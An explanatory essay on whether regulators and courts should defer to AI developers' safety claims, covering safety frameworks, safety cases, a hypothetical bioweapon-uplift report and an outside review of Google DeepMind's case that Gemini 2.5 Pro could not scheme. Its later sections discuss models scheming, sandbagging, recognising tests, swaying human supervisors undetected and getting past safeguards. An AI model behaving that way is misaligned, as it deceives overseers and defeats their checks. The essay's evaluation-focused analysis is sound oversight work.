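# How much deference regulators and courts should give to AI developers' safety claims

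## What deference means when an AI developer says its model is safe

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models usually test them for dangerous abilities before release and publish the results with a safety claim, a statement that the remaining risk is acceptable. Regulators read these claims when deciding whether to step in, and judges encounter them when someone sues a developer or challenges a regulator's decision. In law, deference means accepting another body's judgment because of who made it, even when one might have judged differently. Whether a developer's safety claims should receive deference depends as much on evidence as on law, because the developer is often the only party that has run the tests.

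### What developers publish

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what such models can do, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. Legislators need a measurable definition, so some use the amount of computation that goes into training. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in the European Union's AI Act and one ten times higher in California's SB 53. A model below those thresholds can still be dangerous, so the paper's definition of a frontier safety claim also covers claims about dangerous abilities in such models.

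A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set threshold. At least 12 companies had one by November 2025, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. Developers commit to stronger security and safeguards when tests show a dangerous ability. They also set conditions for halting development or release if the safeguards fall short, as the model-testing organisation METR noted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Bengio and colleagues found that developers lack a clear method for deciding how much risk is acceptable and often set thresholds without tying them to an estimate of real harm.

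A system card is the report a developer publishes with a particular model, giving its test results and describing its safeguards. It usually contains scores, summaries and selected examples, and Vishwarupe and colleagues found that this was too little information for an outside researcher to rerun the tests.

The most demanding of the documents is the safety case, which engineers in nuclear power and aviation have long used. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. The reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show otherwise. A company uses a framework to promise what it will do with all its models, a system card to report what it found in one of them, and a safety case to argue that those findings show the model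 is safe enough. Even a developer that has kept to its framework's thresholds must explain in the safety case why a model below them poses no unacceptable risk.

### The bioweapon report

Suppose a frontier developer sends a report on its new model to a federal regulator with the power to block the release. The developer concludes that the model gives no meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. It tested this by hiring people with no training in biology and giving them planning and laboratory problems. Half could use the model, and the other half had only an internet search engine. The people with the model solved 30 per cent of the problems, and the people without it solved 26 per cent. The developer's safety framework sets the threshold for concern at a gap of ten percentage points, so the developer classes the model as below the threshold. The developer left the problems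 out of the report, saying that a weapon-maker could use them.

Vishwarupe and colleagues discuss a very similar claim, in which an outside team finds no "uplift" (extra ability that a user gains from the model) above a threshold. They write that a reader needs the test procedure, the threshold and the reasons for it, and the scope of the test questions to assess such a claim. Developers almost never publish the procedure or the reasons for the threshold. Someone reading the bioweapon report can therefore check little beyond whether the result of four is below the threshold of ten.

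The developer is making what Buhl and colleagues would call an inability argument, that the model is safe because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. In their example of such an argument, a risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. They offer the figure only as a sketch, but it gives an idea of how much a developer must show, beyond a four-point gap on a test, to support a conclusion about real-world harm.

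The bioweapon report is also simpler than recent practice. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind put stronger safeguards on new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models could help someone create biological weapons. A developer in that position cannot argue that its model is unable to help, so it has to claim that its safeguards will keep dangerous help from the people who want it. Whether that is true depends on what determined users will try as well as on the model.

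### Three acts that share a name

Dotan (2019), in *Deference and Disagreement in Administrative Law*, gives the example of a city council choosing where to put a park. The council defers to a committee of experts if it gives their opinion extra weight because they are experts, and sets aside the site its own members would have preferred. If the committee's reasons convince the council, it is agreeing rather than deferring. Some legal writers use the word more loosely. Lawson and Seidman, in *Deferring to Foreign Law*, note that it can describe anything from fully adhering to another's decision to giving that decision some real weight. In disputes over AI safety, deference covers at least three different acts.

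Judicial deference means that a court accepts an agency's judgment. Suppose the regulator reads the bioweapon report, agrees with it and allows the release, and a public-health group sues the regulator. The judge will ask whether the agency considered the right things and gave a reasoned explanation that fits the evidence. That test is much easier for the agency to pass than if the judge decided afresh whether the model is dangerous.

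Regulatory reliance comes earlier, when the agency's staff decide whether to accept the developer's figures or run their own tests. The prospect of a lawsuit gives the agency reason to do at least some checking, since it would have trouble defending its decision if it had examined nothing. How much more it checks depends a good deal on its staff, money and legal powers.

In an ordinary lawsuit, a judge or jury decides how much evidential weight to give the developer's material. If a victim of an attack sues the developer for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, the developer can produce the bioweapon report to show how careful it was, even if no agency has seen it. The court considers the report alongside everything else that bears on reasonable care, which according to the legal publication Lawfare includes precedent, expert scientific opinion and whether the developer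 broke safety statutes or fell short of industry standards. Jurors defer in Dotan's sense if they accept the test results because they assume the developer knows its own model best, but not if they find the results themselves convincing.

Dotan also distinguishes two kinds of deference, and this distinction matters most for regulatory reliance. In "disagreement deference", the person deferring examines the merits of a decision, would have decided otherwise, and accepts it anyway. In "avoidance deference", the person declines, wholly or partly, to examine the merits. For example, one official might study the 30 and 26 per cent figures, suspect that the volunteers had too little time with the model, and still accept the developer's conclusion. Another might only confirm that the report has all its required headings before filing it and so, unlike the first, would have no chance of catching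 a mistake.

American courts defer to government agencies but not to private companies as such, so an AI developer gets no advantage comparable to an agency's. In *What's This "Deference" You're Talking About?*, the Institute for Justice complains that judges often favour the government's reading of a statute when the government is a party, although no rule gives the defendant's reading more weight in a suit between private parties. (The essay predates a 2024 Supreme Court decision that cut this practice back.) Courts also presume that agency officials act honestly and follow their own procedures, and LSU Law's teaching notes, *Judicial Review*, put the burden of overcoming those presumptions on the challenger.

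An AI developer's safety claim can gain legal protection, mainly when an agency adopts it. On its own, the claim is a company's opinion, which a jury may disbelieve. Once a regulator includes it in a decision as its own finding, a judge will normally set it aside only if the agency acted unreasonably. That added protection makes sense if the agency did its own checking. If the agency just copied the claim, a judge who defers to the agency is in effect deferring to the company.

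Legislators can also attach a presumption to the claim. A presumption is a rule that treats something as true unless the other side disproves it. For example, a statute might require courts to presume that a developer took due care if it followed its published safety framework. The victim in the negligence suit would then have to prove that the developer did not take due care, mostly from documents the developer holds.

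### Law, fact and policy

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 is the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions and how people can challenge those decisions in court. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) sets out the conditions for a challenge, including that the person suing has a real stake in the dispute and that the agency has taken final action. A developer is not an agency, so if it releases a model without any agency having made a decision, the APA gives nobody a way to contest the release itself.

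When there is an agency decision to review, the judge normally works from the record, meaning the documents and evidence the agency had when it decided. Under the U.S. Code's *Scope of review* (2011), a section of the APA, the court reviews the whole record or the parts that the parties cite. According to the Congressional Research Service, the judge may uphold the decision only on the grounds the agency gave, and the agency must point to evidence, not just state a conclusion. What the regulator asks for at the start therefore matters a great deal. If its staff never requested the withheld problems or the volunteers' individual scores, the judge will normally have to do without them too.

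How closely the judge looks then depends on the kind of question. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials, sorts the APA's standards of review into questions of law, policy and fact, and the bioweapon report raises all three. Suppose the governing statute forbids the release of a model that "materially assists" in making a biological weapon. The question of law is whether those words cover help that only a trained biologist could use. The questions of fact are whether the people with the model solved 30 per cent of the problems, and whether the testers drew out the best the model could do. The question of policy is how large a gap the public should tolerate.

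The judge owes the agency no deference on the question of law. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that courts must use their own judgment about what a statute means, even when its words are ambiguous. The agency's reading does not bind the judge, but it may carry weight to the extent that its reasoning is thorough, sound and consistent. The Court observed in the same opinion that the Administrative Procedure Act does require deferential review of agency factfinding and policymaking.

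Safety claims tend to combine these questions. "No meaningful help" is phrased as a finding of fact, but the word "meaningful" includes a judgment about how much danger is acceptable. Vishwarupe and colleagues separate the descriptive claim that a model achieved a certain score from the normative claim that it is safe enough, and they find that developers disclose least where the claim is normative. Regulators can use the same distinction. A developer has a fair case for being believed about the score because it observed the test, at least until someone else can run it. But it has no special standing on the ten-point threshold, because knowing how a model works does not qualify a company to decide what risk other people should bear.

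A court may later find it hard to separate the developer's threshold from its test results. The Congressional Research Service notes that judges are sometimes particularly deferential when an agency makes a prediction from scientific or technical evidence. A forecast that a model will not help weapon-makers is such a prediction. An agency that adopts the developer's whole conclusion may therefore win deference for the threshold as well as the test results.

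### The best-informed party and the least neutral one

The first reason to believe developers is that they know more about their models than outsiders do. They know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development and how it performed on internal tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers never share much of this information with outsiders. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Independent scientists cannot close the gap by building a comparable model, because a state-of-the-art one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A regulator that refused on principle to credit the bioweapon report would be discarding the best evidence available.

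The developer making a safety claim also gains the most from being believed. Bengio and colleagues explain that a developer that holds a model back for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on people who never dealt with the company. These incentives can distort a safety claim even if nobody lies. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), an outside critique of Google DeepMind's argument that its models could not scheme against their developers, lists both conflicted incentives and confirmation bias as hazards when developers write their own safety cases. A team that expects its model to be harmless may stop looking for problems once a test suggests that it is.

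A developer may also know more about its model than anyone else and still not know enough. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. The developer in the example could hand over every file it has and still be wrong about the four points. Disclosure would give the regulator the same evidence the developer had, but that evidence may not reflect what the model can do.

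Regulators and judges have no product to sell, but they understand the technology less well than its developers do. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes the general problem as a "capability-accountability trap". Government needs experts to deal with complex technology, but the more expert an agency becomes, the harder it is for courts, Congress and the public to tell whether it is doing its job. Caputo quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who said during the deliberations over a 1984 air-pollution case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." That is reasonable if the agency understands the matter, but with frontier models the agency may be confused too and defer to the developer. A court that deferred to the agency would then be leaving the decision to the company that wrote the safety report, even though each act of deference was sensible on its own.

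The agency's neutrality also has limits. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo reads the decision as making it easier to see who is responsible for what an agency does, while somewhat reducing the agency's expertise. The official who reads the bioweapon report has no financial stake in the answer, but may now work for an agency head whom the president can remove for giving an answer the president dislikes. A president may want a particular developer to succeed or fail.

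## What a safety case argues and how outside reviewers have tested one

The bioweapon report contains a test result and a conclusion, and the regulator has to guess at the reasoning between them. In a safety case, the developer writes out that reasoning so that a reader can check each step.

### The parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope describes the system and the setting in which the case holds, including who can use the model, what safeguards apply and how long the case stays valid. In their sketch, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and the developer allows for a year of improvement in the prompts and software people combine with it. If progress exceeds that allowance, the developer must prepare a new case. The objectives state what counts as safe enough, such as a maximum yearly chance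 of a disaster. The arguments break each objective into smaller claims that, if true, would together show it is met, and the evidence supports the smallest claims.

Safety engineers use the word "defeater" for a reason why a step in the argument might fail. A defeater might show that a claim is false, or only that the evidence does not support it. The developer can respond by finding better evidence, narrowing the claim, or estimating the remaining risk and explaining why it is acceptable.

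Suppose the regulator sends the bioweapon report back and asks for a safety case. The developer could adapt the pattern that Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out for arguing that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe. The result might look like this:

- Top claim: for the next year, the model, as offered on the developer's website, will not meaningfully help anyone make a biological weapon.
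  - The developer has identified the ways in which people would try to misuse the model. Evidence: interviews with biosecurity experts. Defeater: the experts thought only about beginners, and a trained biologist might gain more.
  - A model that could help with a real weapon would also raise scores on the test problems. Evidence: a comparison of the problems with the work a weapon-maker would have to do. Defeater: the problems leave out the hardest part of that work.
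  - The model raises scores by less than ten percentage points. Evidence: the scores of 30 and 26 per cent. Defeater: the groups were too small to rule out a larger gap.
  - The volunteers got as much out of the model as a determined attacker would. Evidence: records of the time and training they had. Defeater: an attacker could practise for months.
  - A gap of less than ten points means no meaningful help. Evidence: an estimate of how test scores relate to real attacks. Defeater: the developer picked ten because it is a round number.
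  - All of this will stay true for a year. Evidence: a forecast of how much new tools will add to the model's abilities. Defeater: someone releases a much better tool next month.

The original report had evidence only for the claim about scores, and that evidence might be weak. If each group had 100 people and each person tried one problem, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap would run from about minus 8 to plus 16 points, so the true gap could easily be above the threshold of ten.

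The argument also depends on all six branches holding. If a regulator were 90 per cent confident in each branch, and the doubts were unrelated, the regulator could be only 53 per cent confident that all six hold. The top claim might still be true, but the developer would not have shown that it is.

The branch about getting the most out of the model is especially hard to support. Clymer and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the model, or training it further, on examples of people doing the test tasks. If the model still fails, that is strong evidence that it lacks the ability, although they caution that researchers do not have a good understanding of when fine-tuning brings out everything a model can do. They also suggest trying easier versions of the tasks to show how far the model is from being dangerous.

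### Four reasons to call a model safe

The bioweapon case rests on the model's inability to do harm. Clymer and colleagues described inability as one of four safety arguments, which they illustrated with a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant who cannot walk (inability), is in jail (control), or is someone who does not steal (trustworthiness). It may also be reasonable to believe the diamond is safe because the head of a security company says so. Clymer and colleagues called this last argument "deference", meaning reliance on credible AI advisers to judge whether other AI systems are safe. They expected developers to rely first on inability, then on control, then on trustworthiness and finally on AI advisers as models became more powerful.

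In 2024, inability was the easiest of these arguments to make. Clymer and colleagues wrote that tests strongly suggested existing systems could not develop biological weapons on their own or survive and copy themselves on the internet. But they gave the argument their lowest rating for how well it would carry over to stronger systems. They thought an AI able to automate half of a large economy's cognitive work, measured by economic value, would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities.

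The inability argument has weakened much as they predicted, and by 2025 leading developers could no longer make it about biological weapons for some of their new models. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such arguments will probably stop working for the most capable systems, citing the stealth and situational awareness that an OpenAI agent showed in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. A developer can still make the argument for a weaker model, or for a harm that even a strong model is far from being able to cause.

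To make a control argument, a developer must show that neither the model nor its users can get around the safeguards, and that nobody can steal the model and run it without those safeguards. This is now the most usable argument for a model with dangerous abilities, but it too gets harder to make as models improve, because a more capable model may get around safeguards that stopped its predecessor.

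Trustworthiness would be more durable, since a model that reliably behaves well would not need containing. But it is difficult to show that good behaviour in tests will continue in use. Users will try things that testers did not, and a rare input may set off behaviour never seen in testing. A model might also behave well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues thought that addressing these problems would probably require fundamental research advances. Two years later, Barrett and colleagues knew of no safety case establishing that a model was harmless in every setting because its aims matched its developer's. The argument from AI advisers has the same gap, because someone must first show that the advisers are trustworthy.

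### Google DeepMind's case that its model could not scheme

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. It reasoned that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation, such as how people were using and monitoring it. It then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

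Google DeepMind based the high stealth requirement on a comparison with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight had been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as good as those people at hiding its actions.

Six outside reviewers examined the case and published their findings in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Each spent about one day a week on it for three months, which together equals roughly four months of one person's work. They read the published case and Google DeepMind's safety framework and model card (its name for a system card). The company clarified what it meant by the top claim before they started and had a chance to comment on their draft near the end. The reviewers had none of the unpublished engineering records that normally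 accompany a safety case in other industries.

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, developed with the computer scientist John Rushby. Its goal is to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. To avoid groupthink, each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts. Together they then checked the logic, described the system the case was supposed to cover, worked out how it could cause harm, and weighed the evidence. They also wrote counter-cases, structured arguments that the original conclusion does not follow. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was unsafe, because people who write a safety case tend to look for reasons to believe it.

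The reviewers weighed a test result by asking how much more likely it would be if the developer's claim were true than if it were false. The same question applies to the bioweapon report. If a harmless model would produce a small gap in scores 90 per cent of the time, and a dangerous one would do so 60 per cent of the time because the volunteers used it badly, a small gap is only 1.5 times as likely with a harmless model. A regulator who started out undecided should then be only 60 per cent confident that the model is harmless. For Gemini, the reviewers used verbal grades such as "moderate" and "weak" instead of publishing numbers, because the estimates would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They found the exercise more useful for making them think than for the grades it produced.

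### What the reviewers found

The top claim in Google DeepMind's diagram was that a model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the argument for it covered only harm through scheming. The company had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The difference matters a lot for the risk, because Google's staff maintain software that billions of people use.

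The comparison with employees had little evidence behind it. Based on the diagram, the reviewers expected threat modelling and examples, but they found only a short paragraph of reasoning by analogy. They offered two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital led to 45 minutes of erroneous orders and losses of more than $460 million. Nobody at either company had needed to hide anything to cause the damage. Both events were accidents, so neither shows that a clumsy saboteur would have succeeded, and the Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold. But the CrowdStrike case shows that one change can get through ordinary controls and do severe damage, which is enough to put the premise in doubt.

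The tests also provided less support than their number suggested. Google DeepMind had run eleven tests of situational awareness, but nine measured essentially the same behaviour, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Of the five stealth tests, they thought two gave the claim meaningful support and two counted weakly against it. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on these particular tasks, but weak support for the claim that mattered, that it lacked the abilities needed to scheme in real use.

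One reason for the difference is that the model might have performed below its ability, which is known as sandbagging. Google DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but offered nothing to rule it out. Another reason is that people use the model as part of a larger system. The reviewers described that system as having eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and human supervisors, and judged that the tests examined only the language model. Memory could let a system learn about its surroundings over many sessions, even if the model seemed unaware of them in a single test.

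Better tests would have supplied only part of the missing evidence. Engineers typically want systems that could cause severe harm to have a failure probability of around one in a billion, and the reviewers point out that no known method can establish such a figure just by observing behaviour. By a standard statistical rule, establishing it with 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion independent trials without a failure. The reviewers therefore wanted other kinds of evidence, including evidence about how the company controls changes to its models and whether its safety staff can resist commercial pressure.

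The reviewers also questioned whether human supervisors would catch a misbehaving model. An AI system can work too fast and produce too much for people to review, and in Google DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without detection. Google DeepMind had listed several of these weaknesses itself, but had not estimated the risk they left or explained why it was acceptable. The company expected the case to cover the model's immediate successors for four months. The reviewers note that during that time it would be working to improve abilities such as planning and situational awareness, which make products more useful but would undermine the case.

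The reviewers judged the paper as if it had to justify deploying a model, without knowing whether Google DeepMind had used it that way. The model card cited it, but the company's later safety framework called its approach to misalignment exploratory. As research, the paper deserves the reviewers' praise for its clear structure and public tests. Their counter-cases show that a regulator should not have approved Gemini 2.5 Pro on the strength of this paper, but they do not show that the model was dangerous.

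### What the reviewers want developers to supply

The reviewers first recommend that the developer state in the safety case which decision it supports, the exact version of the model and the setting in which people will use it. The developer should also identify the weakest parts of the argument and say what evidence would overturn the conclusion. For each test, reviewers need the full design, including the prompts and tools, the threshold and how the developer chose it, any comparison with human performance, and whatever the developer did to detect sandbagging.

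They also ask for the working documents that engineers keep in other safety-critical industries. One is a hazard log, a running list of what could go wrong, why, and how bad it would be. Others set targets for reducing each risk, match each safety requirement to a test, and estimate the remaining risk. The developer should also say when the case expires and which changes to the model would end it sooner.

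The reviewers accept that some of this material is too sensitive to publish, but they want the developer to state that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions. The developer in the bioweapon example could have done this. Its good reason for keeping the test problems from the public hardly justified withholding them from the regulator.

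### The complaint from safety engineers

In March 2026, a month before the review appeared, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticised how AI researchers had adopted safety cases. Researchers justify using them by their record in industries such as nuclear power and aerospace. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record is relevant only if AI developers also borrow the methods behind it, and that they mostly have not.

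The biggest difference is that engineers in those industries begin the safety case while designing a system and keep revising it until the system is retired. AI safety cases have mostly been arguments that a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues say that an aircraft engine is safe because of the decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that testing is only one part of that. The bioweapon case sketched above has this flaw because none of its branches covers what the developer did while building the model.

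Under their alternative, the developer would start with the hazard and reduce it in stages. For example, a developer may be unable to remove everything a model could learn about weapons from its training data. It could then train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add safeguards for the requests that still get through. At the end, a named person has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. The British regulatory standard is that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the work may stop once the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

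Feakins and colleagues warn that without this kind of work, a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company had already decided. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had objected that safety cases harm people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk, beginning at the start of development.

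They also object to a proposal by Clymer and colleagues that regulators should ask outside experts for a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. Britain's defence ministry had considered and rejected risk cases, which their inventors had meant to replace safety cases. The DeepMind review gives the proposal some support, because its counter-cases served a similar purpose and exposed real weaknesses.

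The criticism about timing is stronger, though it applies more to what developers have done than to what researchers have proposed. Buhl and colleagues had already recommended that developers begin a safety case during development and update it after release. It is less clear how much safer frontier models would be if developers followed the older practice. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners think they do. Feakins and colleagues expect many established quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI, and their own worked example is an incomplete outline.

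### Does the person deciding understand the case?

A good safety case is of limited use if the person approving it does not understand it. Writing one used to be fair evidence that somebody understood it. Barrett and colleagues argue that this is changing, because companies are under pressure to decide quickly and AI can now produce coherent-looking documents that nobody has thought through. In August 2026 they published a trial of a method for checking whether the decision-maker understands enough. Barrett and Bloomfield had both worked on the DeepMind review.

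Under this method, experts first explain why the safety case gives enough understanding for the decision. They must identify its simplifications, say whether these are close enough to the truth, and compare the case with what is known in other fields. The decision-maker then writes a personal statement covering the safety argument, the system, the decision and the reasons for framing the decision that way. The decision-maker should be able to explain each of these, trace its reasoning, predict the effects of changes, challenge it, and say how it might need revising. In the statement, the decision-maker also lists what they do not understand and says whether the decision depends on it.

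Nobody can master every part of a complicated case, so the method allows for "warranted deference". A decision-maker may rely on someone else's understanding of a part, but has to know what role that part plays in the argument and give good grounds for trusting the person. An official reviewing the bioweapon report could write that she cannot judge the statistics herself, that a government statistician has rerun them, and that she would block the release if they were wrong. An official who had only checked that the report had all its headings could not write such an explanation, so the method would make it much easier to spot what Dotan calls avoidance deference.

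Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy tried the method for 12 weeks, with support from a team leader and the method's developer. They played the experts and decision-makers at RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wanted to use an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The team tried to build on Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming.

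Barrett and colleagues found that they could not rely on Google DeepMind's safety case. It assumed Google DeepMind's internal oversight, which a customer does not get when it buys the model. It also concerned harms above $1 billion, by the DeepMind reviewers' definition, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. Many of the doubts about the case remained unresolved. Google DeepMind had presented it as an inability argument, but Barrett and colleagues concluded that it was a control argument because it depended on people watching the model. They recommend that developers give customers a safety case for the model as a component, stating the conditions under which it holds.

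The team then limited the agent to the product development team, added safeguards and ways to withdraw harmful code, and replaced the decision to deploy with a less risky one about whether to invest in more controls and evidence. Barrett and colleagues regard these changes as their main finding, because trying to justify its understanding had led the team to make them. The team still had a list of 18 doubts about the case, most of them unresolved.

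The trial provides less evidence about whether the method can identify someone who does not understand. The team devised tests for the decision-maker but nobody took them, and both the company and the decision were fictional. Writing the personal statements did lead team members to admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the case. Barrett and colleagues also leave open what to do when a chief executive relies on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Each may have good reason to trust the next, but only the engineers have examined the evidence.

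### What a reviewer can check without the model

A reviewer can find many problems with a safety case just by reading it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the reviewers noticed many of their main concerns on the first reading, before any structured analysis, and could have rejected the case then and asked for the missing material if they had been working closely with Google DeepMind. An agency with few technical staff could do the same. Checking a safety case's factual claims takes more access, as the bioweapon example shows.

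| What the reviewer has | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| The safety case | Whether the developer defines "meaningful help", whether the six branches add up to the top claim, whether the cited research supports them, and whether there is a reason for the ten-point threshold |
| The test problems and the developer's records | Whether the individual scores produce the figures of 30 and 26 per cent, whether the problems leave out anything important, how much time and training the volunteers had, and which version of the model they used |
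| The model itself | Whether new volunteers get a similar result, whether other prompts or tools make the model more helpful, and whether any safeguards work as the developer describes |

The DeepMind reviewers say that records can be enough for a meaningful review if they include logs of typical test runs, examples of failures and evidence that the safeguards were operating. But records cover only the tests that the developer chose to run. Somebody has to try different prompts to find out whether the model would do better with them.

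Running more tests does not solve the problem of sandbagging, because a model that is holding back may behave exactly like one that lacks the ability. The DeepMind reviewers criticised the company for not looking inside the model to tell the difference. Buhl and colleagues expect safety cases to depend increasingly on evidence from a model's internal workings and its training. Outsiders can gather that evidence only if the developer lets them do much more than ask the model questions and read its answers.

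## How developers' claims have held up, and who checks them

A regulator who cannot test a model can still ask how earlier safety claims turned out. Researchers have scored developers' promises and whether developers kept them, and a series of incidents in 2026 tested some of the claims more severely.

### What the frameworks commit a company to

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. The team, from the risk-management organisation SaferAI, took the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them into four areas of equal weight. A company got zero on a criterion its framework did not mention and 100 per cent if it met the highest standard. Firm commitments ("we will") earned more than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers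 did the first scoring, and two others then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere scored lowest, with 8, and the median was 18. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it matched the best commitment any company had already made on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score if a company copied every peer's best practice |
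|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, for example with safeguards and security | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The best score in risk analysis was lower than in any other area, which suggests that nobody in the industry does it well. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. None published a probability or severity for the risks it had identified, or committed to a process for finding kinds of risk it had not already listed. In governance, by contrast, good practice exists, but most companies have not adopted it. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

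A reader of the bioweapon report cannot judge its ten-point threshold without a stated risk tolerance, which real frameworks mostly leave out.

Most of the frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for big decisions like pausing development. Several let the company measure its risks against those of its competitors. Such promises are hard to break, so a developer's truthful claim in court that it followed its framework may prove very little. If a statute presumed due care from compliance, the company with the vaguest framework would qualify most easily.

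The scores are less precise than they look as percentages. Stelling and colleagues chose an aspirational benchmark, and they checked whether a company had set a threshold but not whether it was in the right place. Another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead, mainly because they counted only what was written in the frameworks. They disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. They also scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. Even so, the study is good evidence of how little companies committed to in these documents, though a company may do more or less than it wrote down.

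### Whether developers kept their promises

Stelling and colleagues give an example of a company doing less than it committed to. In its safety framework, xAI committed to sharing evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card. An earlier draft of the framework had specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, from August 2025, had no such thresholds. Other companies have also weakened their commitments, and because they seldom publish a log of changes with reasons, outsiders have trouble telling whether a change was a sensible revision or just a weaker commitment.

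In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping eight commitments from 2023. The average score was 53 per cent overall but only 17 per cent for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it without safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* also ranks weight security lowest, and ranks measures for tracing the origin of content, such as watermarks, highest.

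Anyone can check for a watermark, but a company has legitimate reasons not to publish how it protects its model weights. The low score for security may therefore reflect secrecy as much as neglect. A regulator would have to inspect the company's security to tell the difference, and until then should not assume the company has kept its promise.

### When a model recognises a test

Honestly reported test scores can still mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). They trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But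 the models often reasoned that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this belief made covert actions rarer, so they could not rule out that it explained some of the improvement.

Reviewers have had the same difficulty with released models. In early 2026, METR judged the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to be low but worried that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the evidence, according to PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*.

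A pass is weaker evidence of good behaviour if a badly behaved model can recognise the test, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a well-behaved model would pass a test of its conduct 95 per cent of the time and a badly behaved one 20 per cent of the time. A regulator who first thought the two equally likely could be 83 per cent confident after a pass that the model was well behaved. Now suppose the badly behaved model recognises the test four times out of five, and then does as well as the good one. It would pass 80 per cent of the time, and a pass would leave the regulator only 54 per cent confident, though the system card would look the same.

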